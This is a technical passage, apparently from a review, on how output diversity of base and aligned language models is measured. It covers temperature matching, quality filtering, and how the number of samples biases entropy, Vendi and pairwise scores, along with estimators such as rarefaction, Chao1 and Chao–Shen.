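Lower entropy could explain this pattern if the trained model kept repeating the same attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore kept the base model at T = 0.6 and raised the temperature of a version trained with reinforcement learning until the two models' entropies roughly matched. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, this required T = 0.9, which raised the trained model's entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's. They conclude that reduced entropy contributes to the narrowing but does not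 fully account for it.

The test supports that conclusion for mathematics and this kind of training. It does not measure diversity directly, because a model that finds one correct solution ten times gets the same pass@k as a model that finds ten different correct solutions. A higher temperature may add both errors and new approaches, so the remaining gap could reflect lost accuracy as well as a narrower range of approaches.

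*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* shows that two distributions can have the same entropy and still differ. The study prompted a base model, OLMo-1B, with short prefixes from its training corpus and compared its continuations with the real ones. By default, each prefix had three tokens and each continuation two. The study computed entropy from a matrix of embedding similarities, as in the Vendi score, and adjusted for the variety of the prefixes. At a temperature of 1, the model's continuations were less varied than the training data. Raising the temperature to about 1.9 made the entropies roughly equal.

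The study then checked the matched continuations with two scores. The first, precision, is the share of generated text that falls within the estimated range of the training data. The second is the negative log-likelihood under another language model, where a higher value means less plausible text. The study also tested its own correction, which leaves the temperature unchanged and gives more weight to the rarer ones among ten candidate continuations.

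| Continuations | Precision | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1.000 | 4.679 |
| OLMo at T ≈ 1.9 | 0.930 | 4.938 |
| OLMo with reweighted candidates | 0.979 | 3.713 |

At the matched entropy, 7% of the generated text fell outside the range of the training data, and the text was less plausible under the second model. Some of the added variety therefore came from continuations unlike the real ones. It is unclear how much of the loss in quality the higher temperature caused, because there are no figures for the same model at T = 1.

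The study treats the reweighted candidates as better on both scores, but a lower negative log-likelihood is not always an improvement if the aim is to resemble the training data. The reweighted continuations were 0.97 below the training data's value, while those at T ≈ 1.9 were only 0.26 above it. Because the study included no aligned model and used such short continuations, T ≈ 1.9 is not a guide to matching a base and an aligned model on full answers.

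### Temperatures tuned to equal quality

To test whether an aligned model is less diverse than a base model at equal quality, experimenters set a quality target that both models can reach. They tune each model's temperature to meet that target on one set of prompts, then measure diversity on another.

This often means making the aligned model worse. In the invented sweep, it has to run at T = 1.4 to match the base model at T = 0.6, and half of its outputs at that temperature are unacceptable. It then gives 6.5 kinds of answer, of which 3.3 are acceptable, while the base model gives 5.0, of which 2.6 are acceptable. Much of the aligned model's measured variety therefore consists of different kinds of failure.

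The temperature needed to match quality may also be extreme. Raising Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to T = 1.5 lowered its score by only 0.81 points, less than its measured lead of 2.23 points over its base model. At T = 1, the largest group contained 97% of the aligned model's outputs for the median prompt and 38% of the base model's, but the base model's more varied answers were also worse. Closing that quality gap would require raising the aligned model's temperature above 1.5, lowering the base model's, or both.

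Two models with the same average quality can have very different spreads of scores. A base model whose answers all score 5 out of 10 can have the same average as an aligned model that writes excellent answers half the time and nonsense otherwise. The experimenter should therefore compare the distributions of quality scores as well as their averages.

### Counting only acceptable outputs

The other version of this protocol keeps the temperatures unchanged. The experimenter chooses a quality test in advance, applies it to the same number of outputs from each model, and counts the different kinds of output that pass. This suits someone who wants as many usable alternatives as possible from a fixed number of attempts.

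Shypula and colleagues applied the idea to Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models, in two sizes each, and to their aligned versions. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that described a kind of input and let the model decide what the program should do with it. Every model wrote 32 programs per task, with three types of prompt: one without examples, one with two examples and one that also asked for reasoning.

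The next table gives effect sizes (differences in means divided by the standard deviation). A positive value means the second type of model scored higher. The middle column counts different valid programs, meaning ones that ran on every test. The last column uses an encoder to compare all programs, valid or not.

| Comparison on programming tasks | Different valid programs | Embedding-based diversity |
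|---|---|---|
| Base, then supervised fine-tuning | +1.36 | −0.42 |
| Base, then DPO | +1.10 | −2.37 |
| Base, then reinforcement learning | +1.54 | −2.12 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | +2.49 | −2.29 |

Every type of aligned model produced a greater number of different valid programs than the base models. By the embedding-based score, DPO and reinforcement learning clearly reduced diversity, while the small drop after supervised fine-tuning was not statistically significant. Models trained with reinforcement learning gained over supervised fine-tuned models by writing many more valid programs, although those programs were more alike.

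For creative writing, they used 100 story prompts and a judge model, GPT-4.1 mini. Instead of a pass mark, they weighted each pair of stories by quality on a scale from 0 to 1:

score for a pair = quality of story 1 × quality of story 2 × (1 − similarity)

The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 on a scale of 0 to 100, using the prompt without examples. Tulu 3 is a family of aligned models trained from the same Llama base models. The reinforcement-learned versions here used the PPO algorithm.

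| Model | Quality | Diversity before weighting | Diversity after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, base | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
| Tulu 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| Tulu 8B, reinforcement learning | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 |
| Llama 8B, Instruct | 37.3 | 47.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama 70B, base | 56.1 | 59.9 | 18.0 |
| Tulu 70B, supervised fine-tuning | 68.3 | 56.8 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 70B, reinforcement learning | 92.0 | 21.2 | 16.0 |
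| Llama 70B, Instruct | 69.4 | 29.1 | 11.3 |

Before weighting, each base model is the most diverse model of its size. After weighting, the reinforcement-learned 8B model scores almost twice as high as its base model, but the 70B one scores lower than its base model.

### Whether the quality test favours aligned models

Preference training teaches a model to write what graders like, so the aligned model may get higher quality scores because it was trained to meet that target. In that case, counting only outputs graded as acceptable would bias the diversity comparison in its favor.

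The objection is weaker for the programs, because the test is whether they run, which isn't a matter of taste. Base models could still lose marks for putting other text around a working program, but Shypula and colleagues wrote software to extract the programs from such outputs.

One of their program scores favours models that fail often, because it compares all pairs of programs and counts a valid program and an invalid one as fully different. A model that writes the same working program 16 times and fails 16 times scores 0.52, the same as a model that writes two different working programs 16 times each. The comparison among valid programs avoids this problem because it excludes invalid ones. However, it covers only different types of aligned model, so it does not show whether a base model's valid programs are more varied than an aligned model's.

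The objection is stronger for the stories. Quality enters the formula twice, once for each story in a pair, so doubling the quality of every story quadruples the score. If quality counted only once, a rough estimate from multiplying the published averages is that the 8B base model and its reinforcement-learned version would both score about 22, instead of 9.9 and 19.0. At 70B, the base model would lead by about 34 to 19. Counting quality twice is reasonable if a user needs both stories in a pair to be good, but the aligned 8B model's advantage depends on that choice.

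Alignment also does not guarantee a high quality score for stories. Meta's own aligned Llama models had lower weighted diversity than their base models in 10 of 12 comparisons across both generations, both sizes and all three prompts. The Tulu models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning had higher weighted diversity than their base models in 19 of 21 comparisons. The finding that preference training increases usable variety in stories therefore holds for Tulu but not for alignment in general.

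The prompt can matter as much as the training. Adding two examples to the prompt lowered the 70B base model's weighted diversity from 18.0 to 10.1 but raised that of the Tulu model trained with reinforcement learning from 16.0 to 18.6, so the Tulu model scored higher.

Shypula and colleagues' results for different stages of alignment are less secure. Using a statistical test on the stories, they report that reinforcement learning raised weighted diversity over supervised fine-tuning, with an effect size of 2.76 and p = 0.008. In their published raw scores, however, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored higher in only four of nine comparisons. A test on those scores could not give such a clear result, so the tables of test results and raw scores must differ in some way that the paper does not explain.

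When the score uses a pass mark, the experimenter can test the objection by changing the pass mark. Suppose a judge scores a base model's ten different answers at 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 8, while an aligned model gives three kinds of answer, all scoring at least 7.

| Pass mark | Acceptable kinds, base | Acceptable kinds, aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 |

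Reporting only one row could favour either model. Showing the count at several pass marks, and the share of outputs that pass, lets readers apply their own standard. Changing the pass mark cannot correct for a judge biased towards the aligned model's style, so human raters or a mechanical test should check at least a sample of the judge's decisions.

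## How the number of outputs per prompt changes the score

The number of outputs per prompt, K, affects diversity scores even when the models and all other settings stay the same. Many studies keep K small because generating and sorting outputs takes a lot of resources. *SENECA* (2026), for example, describes about ten as typical for methods that estimate a model's uncertainty from repeated answers. Ten outputs can show that a model gives few different answers, but they can't show how many a highly varied model can give.

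### One model with 100 answers, another with 5

Suppose a base model has 100 equally likely answers to a prompt and an aligned model has 5. Each answer is a fixed sentence of ten different words, and no two answers share a word. The next table shows the average scores for several values of K, with the base model's score first in each cell.

| Score | K = 2 | K = 10 | K = 16 | K = 100 | Limit as K grows |
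|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different answers | 2.0 / 1.8 | 9.6 / 4.5 | 14.9 / 4.9 | 63.4 / 5.0 | 100 / 5 |
| Pooled distinct-1 | 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.96 / 0.45 | 0.93 / 0.30 | 0.63 / 0.05 | 0 / 0 |
| Self-BLEU (higher means less diverse) | 0.01 / 0.20 | 0.09 / 0.87 | 0.14 / 0.96 | 0.63 / 1.00 | 1 / 1 |
| Plug-in entropy, in nats | 0.69 / 0.55 | 2.24 / 1.38 | 2.67 / 1.47 | 4.04 / 1.59 | 4.61 / 1.61 |
| Vendi score (exponential of the average entropy) | 2.0 / 1.7 | 9.4 / 4.0 | 14.5 / 4.4 | 56.6 / 4.9 | 100 / 5 |
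| Mean pairwise distance | 0.99 / 0.80 | 0.99 / 0.80 | 0.99 / 0.80 | 0.99 / 0.80 | 0.99 / 0.80 |
| Mean pairwise distance, including self-pairs | 0.50 / 0.40 | 0.89 / 0.72 | 0.93 / 0.75 | 0.98 / 0.79 | 0.99 / 0.80 |

The first row uses the formula for random words from the section on length, with answers in place of words. At K = 10 the base model gives about twice as many different answers as the aligned model, although it can give 20 times as many. The ratio is 13 at K = 100 and reaches 20 only at around K = 500, because the aligned model's count levels off early while the base model's keeps rising.

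At K = 10, the base model's answers are all different in 63% of samples, so those samples don't show how many more answers it could give. A model with 1,000 equally likely answers would average 9.96 different ones, barely more than the base model's 9.56.

Counts of different answers are not comparable between studies that sample different numbers of outputs per prompt (K). The same base model would average 9.6 different answers with K = 10 and 39.5 with K = 50.

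### Distinct-n and self-BLEU

Pooled distinct-n falls as K rises because each additional output adds words to the pool, just as longer outputs do. In the example, the aligned model's score falls from 0.90 at K = 2 to 0.05 at K = 100, although its five answers stay the same.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) computes distinct-n on ten pooled outputs per prompt and also reports EAD. For pairs of tokens, it sets EAD's vocabulary size to the number of possible pairs, so EAD falls almost exactly as distinct-2 does when the number of outputs per prompt increases.

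Self-BLEU rises with K because each output has more references it could match. In the example, an output scores 1 if the same sentence appears among the other K − 1 outputs and 0 otherwise. The gap between the models is 0.19 at K = 2, 0.78 at K = 10 and 0.37 at K = 100. With enough outputs the gap disappears, because every sentence has a duplicate.

Some researchers instead calculate BLEU for each pair of outputs and average the results, which removes the dependence on K. In the example, that average would be 0.01 for the base model and 0.20 for the aligned model at any K. The name "self-BLEU" can refer to either version. *Beyond Surface Alignment* describes self-BLEU as average pairwise BLEU, but its formula uses all the other outputs together as references, as does the formula in *Intent Factored Generation*.

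### Entropy and the Vendi score

An experimenter who has sorted the outputs into kinds can calculate the entropy of their observed shares. If nᵢ of the K outputs are of kind i, the plug-in estimate is

plug-in entropy = −Σᵢ (nᵢ/K) ln(nᵢ/K)

The entropy estimated from K outputs is highest when all K differ, and then equals ln K. This maximum is 2.30 nats at K = 10 and 2.77 at K = 16, both well below the base model's true entropy of ln 100, or 4.61 nats.

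The Vendi score cannot exceed K, the number of outputs per prompt. Karouzos and colleagues calculated it separately for each prompt from 16 outputs, so none of their checkpoints could score above 16. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, prove that when outputs are identical within a kind and have zero similarity across kinds, the non-zero eigenvalues in the Vendi formula equal each kind's observed share of the outputs. In that case, the Vendi score is the exponential of the plug-in entropy, so it has the same bias.

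The entropy rate and branching factor have no such cap. They use the model's token probabilities, so K mainly affects how precise the average is.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that plug-in entropy was also too low on real answers. They asked five instruction-tuned models questions from four datasets, and compared the estimates with a reference entropy computed from 100 answers and their probabilities. With ten answers, the mean squared error of the plug-in estimate was between 0.09 and 0.68 on HotpotQA, where each question has one correct answer. It was between 1.64 and 2.04 on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset with up to 15 reference answers per question.

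The difference between these two datasets fits the idea that varied answers cause a larger bias, but the error was only 0.35 for one model on a set of questions with up to 722 correct kinds of answer. The reference value is probably somewhat low too, because even 100 answers can miss rare kinds.

### Equal K does not mean equal bias

With K = 10 outputs per prompt, plug-in entropy is too low by about 2.4 nats for the base model in the example and 0.23 nats for the aligned one. With K = 16, it is too low by 1.9 and 0.14 nats. The true gap between the models is 3.0 nats, but the measured gap is about 0.9 at K = 10 and 1.2 at K = 16. The bias is larger for the more diverse model, so using the same K for both models does not remove it from the comparison. Adding prompts reduces random error but not this bias, so the average measured gap is still too small.

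Using the same K for both models can still reverse their ranking. Suppose one model gives the same answer half the time and otherwise picks evenly among 1,000 others, while a second model picks evenly among 12 answers. The first has the higher true entropy, 4.15 nats against 2.48. At K = 10, however, its plug-in entropy averages 1.47 nats against 1.85, and it gives an average of 6.0 different answers against 7.0. By K = 20, the first model gives more different answers, averaging 11.0 against 9.9.

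The size of this problem depends on how much weight a score gives rare answers. Pasarkar and Dieng extend the Vendi score to a family of scores that differ in their order, q. Lower orders give rare kinds more weight. The next table shows approximate scores for the model with the favourite answer, again assuming zero similarity between kinds.

| Order | True value | Typical value at K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
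| 0 (number of kinds) | 1,001 | 6.0 |
| 1 (the usual Vendi score) | 63 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring the diversity of image generators, because low orders are sensitive to rare items. Low orders are a poor choice for a sample of ten outputs, because most rare items do not appear in it.

### Vendi scores that keep rising

Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026) prove in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score never falls as the sample grows. The logarithm of the score is the entropy of a matrix that averages one term per output. Leaving out one output from a sample of K + 1 gives K + 1 possible smaller samples, and the average of their matrices equals the matrix of the full sample. Because entropy is concave, the entropy of an average is at least as high as the average of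 the entropies, so the full sample's log score is at least as high as the average log score of the smaller samples.

They also found that, with a Gaussian similarity function, the Vendi scores of three datasets of real images (ImageNet, FFHQ and MS-COCO) were still rising substantially near 20,000 images, the practical limit for an exact calculation. Images from pretrained generators scored lower than real ones at every sample size.

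*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* shows that the measured gap can also widen as the sample grows. When the sample grew from 10,000 to 20,000, the prompt-adjusted Vendi score rose from 28.5 to 40.5 for real photographs with captions and from 22.5 to 30.3 for the image generator SDXL, which widened the gap from 6.0 to 10.3. For text, the gap between training data and the output of three base models generally widened too.

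The proof holds for any sample size as long as the draws are independent, so it applies to a handful of text outputs. The image curves do not show how large the bias is for text, because they describe whole datasets with many kinds of picture, while a per-prompt score covers answers to a single request.

The number of outputs needed for the Vendi score to converge also depends on the similarity function. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (Ospanov and Farnia, 2024) found that fewer than 10,000 samples are enough when the function works in a limited number of dimensions, but not when it is Gaussian. Cosine similarity between text embeddings has limited dimensions, but ten outputs can span at most ten of an encoder's 768 dimensions, so this finding doesn't show that the score has converged at K = 10.

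A standard formula for the size of the bias also fails at small K, because it needs many more outputs than possible answers. Farnia and colleagues cite this approximation for plug-in entropy as (r − 1)/(2K), where r is the number of possible answers. At K = 10, it gives 0.20 nats for the aligned model in the example, close to the actual 0.23, but 4.95 nats for the base model, which is more than that model's entire entropy.

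### Averages over pairs

The number of outputs per prompt, K, does not bias mean pairwise distance, provided that K is at least 2 and no output is compared with itself. Each pair consists of two independent draws, so the average has the same expected value at any K. A larger K only makes the estimate more precise.

Some calculations average the whole K × K distance matrix for a prompt's K outputs, including the zero distance between each output and itself. This multiplies the score by (K − 1)/K. The ratio between two models' scores stays the same if both use the same K, but different values of K create a false gap. If each model's outputs have a true average distance of 0.80, a model with 5 outputs per prompt would score 0.64 and one with 20 would score 0.76.

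Even without bias, mean pairwise distance shows the 20-fold difference in the example only as 0.99 against 0.80. The order-2 Vendi score, which Farnia and colleagues call RKE, expresses the same information as an effective number of outputs. For a whole distribution, it is 1 divided by the average squared similarity between two independent draws, which is 100 and 5 in the example. The formula for a sample also includes each output's similarity to itself, which is always 1, so the score can never exceed K. At K = 10, it is only about 9.2 and 3.6.

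### A base model close to the ceiling

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Liu sampled ten responses per question at a temperature of 1 and grouped those with similar wording.

| Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned | Highest possible at K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of clusters | 9.26 | 3.58 | 10 |
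| Average plug-in entropy, in nats | 2.158 | 0.832 | 2.303 |
| Questions with only one cluster | 1.0% | 28.5% | 100% |

The tuned model is clearly less varied, but the ratio of 2.6 between the cluster counts probably understates the difference in the number of answers each model can give. If all answers were equally likely, an average of 9.26 clusters would correspond to about 58 possible answers and 3.58 to slightly under 4, a ratio of about 15. Real answers are not equally likely, so 15 is not an estimate of the true ratio. But the calculation does show that near the count's ceiling, a small change in the count can reflect a large change in the number of possible answers. An average of 9.0 clusters would correspond to 42 answers and 9.5 to 87.

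The ceiling also affects Liu's comparisons of training stages. The average fell by 14%, from 9.28 clusters for the base version of Mistral-7B to 8.01 for Zephyr, a version trained with DPO. By the same calculation, that would be a fall of two thirds, from 60 possible answers to 20. The average fell only from 9.46 for Llama-3.1-8B to 9.31 for its Tulu 3 version, and Liu concludes that this training caused minimal narrowing. But with ten outputs, the average would hardly have changed even if the model had lost a moderate share of many possible answers.

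Liu also varied K for the tuned Qwen model on 790 questions. The share of questions with a single cluster was 46% at K = 3 and 40% at both K = 7 and K = 10. This is good evidence that the model repeats itself on those questions, but it does not show how many different answers the base model gives.

The cluster counts also depend on the grouping rule. Liu put two responses together if the bigrams they shared made up at least 40% of all the bigrams that appeared in either one. Responses could also join a cluster through a chain of similar ones, so an extra output can merge two clusters and lower the count.

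The exact clustering rule is uncertain. Liu describes the bigrams as pairs of characters and reports that tuned Mistral-7B gave a single cluster on 1% of 200 questions. In another test, with a stricter threshold of 60%, it gave a single cluster on 63% of 30 questions. A stricter threshold can only split clusters, so the two tests probably used different rules.

When Liu instead used classifiers that test whether two responses imply each other, the tuned Qwen model averaged between 4.7 and 5.4 clusters. The base model could not have had more than 10, so the ratio would have been at most 2.1.

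Length has an even larger effect. The main results use a default cap of 40 tokens. On 50 questions, Liu raised the cap for the tuned model:

| Cap in tokens | Average words per response | Average number of clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26.9 | 3.02 |
| 100 | 68.8 | 7.46 |
| 200 | 115.2 | 8.30 |

Liu attributes part of this rise to the grouping rule, because longer responses share a smaller proportion of their bigrams. At 200 tokens and K = 10, the tuned model is also close to the maximum number of clusters, so a base model could have at most 1.2 times as many.

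## Correcting for sample size and dividing the sampling budget

Equal-sized samples from a base model and an aligned one underestimate the base model's variety more, because they miss more of its answers. Experimenters can cut down the larger sample, estimate what the samples missed, or draw more outputs. They can also compute each answer's probability directly when answers are very short, but full responses require sampling.

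### Rarefaction

Suppose 16 outputs from one model fall into five kinds of answer, which occur 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 times. Another study drew only ten outputs from a second model and also found five kinds. Rarefaction calculates how many kinds a random ten of the first model's outputs would contain on average. The calculation is the one behind HD-D, with kinds of answer in place of words and without the final division. If kind i occurs Kᵢ times among K outputs, then

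expected kinds in k outputs = Σᵢ (1 − C(K − Kᵢ, k)/C(K, k))

| Kind | Times among 16 outputs | Chance of appearing in 10 of them |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1.000 |
| B | 4 | 0.992 |
| C | 2 | 0.875 |
| D | 1 | 0.625 |
| E | 1 | 0.625 |
| Total | 16 | 4.117 |

At equal sample size, the second model gives 5 kinds of answer and the first gives 4.1. Each term in the sum has the same form as pass@k, but it uses the number of answers of one kind instead of the number of correct answers.

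For scores without such a formula, the experimenter can score many random subsets of size k and average the results. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Kopteva, 2026) does this for word entropy on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents where the amount of text varies between observations. It repeatedly draws the same number of words from each observation and averages the entropies. The method stores only the 200 most common words, so it measures how evenly the agents use those words and misses differences in rare vocabulary.

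Rarefaction can only adjust estimates to a smaller sample size. It makes samples of 16 and 10 outputs comparable, but the estimates for both models still have the bias of a sample of 10. It also keeps the groups found in the full sample, so two outputs in the subset can count as one group even if they were linked only by an output outside it.

### Rarefying length and sample size together

The same idea can equalise the amount of text. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk to each other for 1,000 rounds to test whether the content narrowed. They ran this three times with each of five models. Messages may differ in number and length between the start and the end of a conversation, which would affect the Vendi score.

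To remove both differences, they divided each conversation into three phases and cut the text of each phase into blocks of exactly 16 tokens. They drew ten blocks at random from a phase, computed their Vendi score and divided it by ten, then averaged the result over 200 draws. The score fell from 0.716 in the first phase to 0.696 in the last, or from 7.2 to 7.0 effective blocks out of ten. This narrowing was small, with a 95% interval for the change of −0.038 to −0.003.

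The 200 draws reduce the noise from choosing blocks, but they all reuse the same conversations. Kong and colleagues therefore didn't count the draws as independent evidence. They calculated the interval by resampling model families and then conversations.

A block of sixteen tokens is often only a fragment of a sentence, so the score can miss similarities in the overall argument. The scores also apply only to one block size. In a separate comparison with Reddit discussions, Kong and colleagues used twenty blocks of 100 tokens, and the models' average score was 0.249. The topics and some of the models differed too, but even for the same text there would be no reason to expect the two settings to give the same score.

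To adapt the method to per-prompt diversity, an experimenter should take at most one block from each output, because two blocks from the same output would mix within-text diversity into the score.

### Estimating what the sample missed

Other corrections use the rare answers in a sample to estimate how much the sample missed. Let U be the number of different answers observed, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. In the 16 outputs above, U = 5, f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 1.

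| Estimator | Formula | Result for the 16 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in entropy | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, with pᵢ = Kᵢ/K | 1.30 nats |
| Miller–Madow entropy | plug-in entropy + (U − 1)/(2K) | 1.42 nats |
| Good–Turing coverage, c | 1 − f₁/K | 0.875 |
| Good–Turing number of answers | U/c | 5.7 |
| Chao1 number of answers | U + f₁²/(2f₂) | 7.0 |
| Chao–Shen entropy | −Σ c pᵢ ln(c pᵢ) / (1 − (1 − c pᵢ)^K) | 1.52 nats |

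The Miller–Madow correction adds the approximate amount by which plug-in entropy underestimates the true entropy. It calculates this amount from the number of distinct answers observed, because the true number is unknown, so it adds too little when many answers remain unseen.

Coverage is the share of the model's probability that belongs to answers already in the sample. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains that the number of things seen once is evidence about the chance that the next draw will be new. In the example, that chance is about 2/16.

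Dividing U by coverage gives the number of answers only if all answers are equally likely. McCabe and colleagues make this assumption when they define coverage as the fraction of all possible kinds that the sample contains. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time quickly reaches coverage above 0.9, even if it has hundreds of other answers.

Chao1 estimates the number of unseen answers from how many answers were seen once (f₁) and how many were seen twice (f₂). When answers have uneven probabilities, it is best read as a lower bound. It is undefined when no answer occurs exactly twice, but a variant avoids this by replacing the last term with f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)).

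The Chao–Shen estimator multiplies each observed share by the coverage, which leaves some probability for unseen answers. It then divides each term in the entropy sum by the chance that an answer with that share would appear in the sample.

### Why 16 outputs are too few for 100 answers

These corrections work well for a model with five equally likely answers. With K = 16, the average Miller–Madow estimate is 1.59 nats, close to the true 1.61. For a model with 100 equally likely answers, the true values are 100 answers and 4.61 nats, but the estimates depend on how many repeats happen to occur:

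| Content of the 16 outputs | Share of samples | Good–Turing number | Chao1 | Miller–Madow entropy | Chao–Shen entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 different answers | 28% | Undefined | Undefined | 3.24 | Undefined |
| One answer twice, 14 once | 40% | 120 | 113 | 3.12 | 4.79 |
| Two answers twice, 12 once | 21% | 56 | 50 | 3.01 | 4.04 |
| Three answers twice, 10 once | 5% | 35 | 30 | 2.89 | 3.59 |

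One extra coincidence halves the estimated number of answers. The Chao1 variant is always defined, but it is just as unstable, with estimates of 136, 61, 36 and 24. Miller–Madow is stable, but its estimates are far too low. It raises the average measured gap between the two models from 1.2 to 1.5 nats, half the true gap of 3.0.

The sample also provides little information about larger numbers of possible answers. A model with 1,000 equally likely answers would produce 16 different answers in 89% of samples and a single repeat in 11%. In the samples with a single repeat, Chao1 would again estimate 113 possible answers.

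Undefined estimates can also bias an average over prompts. If the software drops them, it removes the prompts with the most varied answers, and most of the dropped estimates will come from the base model.

### Tests on language models

McCabe and colleagues argue that unseen answers are common at typical sample sizes. If the frequencies of different kinds of answer follow Zipf's law, ten outputs should miss at least one kind when there are more than four. They compared the Chao–Shen estimator with their own in the experiment that showed the bias of plug-in entropy. The ranges below cover the experiment's five models.

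| Dataset | Mean squared error, plug-in | Chao–Shen | Hybrid estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (one correct answer) | 0.09–0.68 | 0.08–0.56 | 0.06–0.45 |
| BioASQ (up to 15 reference answers) | 1.64–2.04 | 0.96–1.31 | 0.69–0.83 |

The hybrid had the lowest error for every model on all four datasets. Its typical error on BioASQ was still 0.8 to 0.9 nats, enough to throw off the estimated effective number of answers by a factor of more than two.

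Their hybrid estimates the number of answers by taking the larger of the Good–Turing number and a soft count, which is based on a classifier's scores for how strongly the two responses in each pair imply each other. When all K responses differ, the Good–Turing number is undefined, so the hybrid uses only the soft count, which can't exceed K. For the model with 100 answers, the hybrid would therefore give at most 16 when all 16 outputs differ but at least 120 when one answer repeats, so the less varied sample would get the much higher estimate. McCabe and colleagues didn't test base models, which are likely to produce samples without repeats more often.

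Larger samples allow extrapolation. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, estimated how many new answers would appear in t × K further outputs:

new answers = Σₛ hₛ fₛ, with hₛ = −(−t)^s × Pr(Bin(m, 1/(t + 1)) ≥ s)

Here fₛ is the number of answers seen exactly s times. The signs alternate, so when t is above 1 the terms would swing between large positive and negative values without the probability at the end. That probability is the chance of at least s successes in m trials, and it shrinks the later terms. They chose m by testing on held-out outputs.

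For their diversity test, they asked each of nine aligned or commercial models 1,000 times to name an application of language models, grouped the responses by embedding distance, and set t to 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest observed number of distinct answers, with 696 to Mistral-7B-Instruct's 658, but Mistral had a higher estimated total, with 3,155 to Claude's 3,013.

The reversal is weak evidence that Mistral is more varied. Li and colleagues found that their predictions closely matched held-out data, but only up to t = 3, and they checked this on counts of theorems and diseases, not open-ended answers. For seven of the nine models, the estimated total was between 4.2 and 4.8 times the observed count, so the extrapolation mostly multiplied the counts by a similar factor. A small difference in that factor determined which model ranked first.

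### Equal coverage instead of equal K

Another option is to compare two models when their samples have captured the same share of each model's probability. In the example with 100 and 5 equally likely answers, this means drawing many more outputs from the base model:

| Coverage | Outputs, aligned | Different answers, aligned | Outputs, base | Different answers, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 3 | 2.4 | 67 | 49 |
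| 97% | 16 | 4.9 | 355 | 97 |

The ratio in both rows is 20, the true ratio. At K = 16 for both models, it is about 3. With unequal probabilities, the ratio would match the true one less closely, but equal coverage would still avoid comparing a nearly complete sample with a very incomplete one.

The method fails when the base model's sample is too small. Sixteen outputs from the base model give 15% coverage, while a single output from the aligned model gives 20%, so shrinking the aligned sample cannot make the two equal.

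Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, used equal coverage to compare factual claims from 27 systems on 155 topics. They put 200 prompts on each topic to every system, split the responses into claims and grouped claims with the same meaning. They then estimated each sample's coverage with a refined formula:

coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

where n is the number of claims. For the 16 outputs above it gives 0.883 instead of 0.875. For each topic, they reduced every system's sample to the lowest coverage that any system reached, and took the exponential of the entropy as the score.

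Diversity generally rose with release date, except in the Qwen family, and larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. All the models were instruction-tuned, so these results do not measure the effect of alignment. The formula also assumes independent draws, but claims from the same response are drawn together. The large sample, about 70 million claims, avoids some of this problem.

Coverage depends heavily on correct grouping. If a classifier wrongly separates two paraphrases, both may count as answers seen once, which lowers coverage and raises the estimated number of unseen answers.

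### Plotting the score against k

A rarefaction curve shows the expected score for every k from 1 to K. Comparing two models' curves shows whether their ranking changes as the sample grows, which scores at a single k can't show. The end of the curve also shows how complete the sample is. When the score is the number of different answers, the last step rises by exactly f₁/K, which is 1 minus the Good–Turing coverage. In the example with 16 outputs, this rise is 0.125 answers.

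The curve can also show how many outputs are needed to reach a given amount of variety. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) set the entropy of a full pool of ideas from an ordinary prompt as a target and counted how many outputs other prompting methods needed to reach it. The averages ranged from 6.6 to 23.6 outputs.

*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) builds its measure from a different kind of curve. A base model scores the responses to a prompt one after another, and aₖ is the surprisal per byte of the k-th response given the previous k − 1, averaged over random orders. If responses repeat each other, later ones become easier to predict and the curve falls. The final score multiplies the last point on the curve by a coherence term, which is lower when the scoring model assigns low probability to the individual responses.

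They drew ten responses per prompt, each up to 100 tokens long, at T = 1 from four stages of OLMo-2-7B, and used Qwen2.5-3B as the scoring model. They cut the responses for each prompt to the same number of bytes at every stage and dropped prompts where this left fewer than 50 bytes.

| Stage | 150 AlpacaEval prompts | 39 NoveltyBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.329 | 0.369 |
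| DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.281 | 0.303 |

Most of the drop in diversity came with supervised fine-tuning. On AlpacaEval, the curves for all later stages were below the base model's from the second response onwards, so the result doesn't depend on using ten responses.

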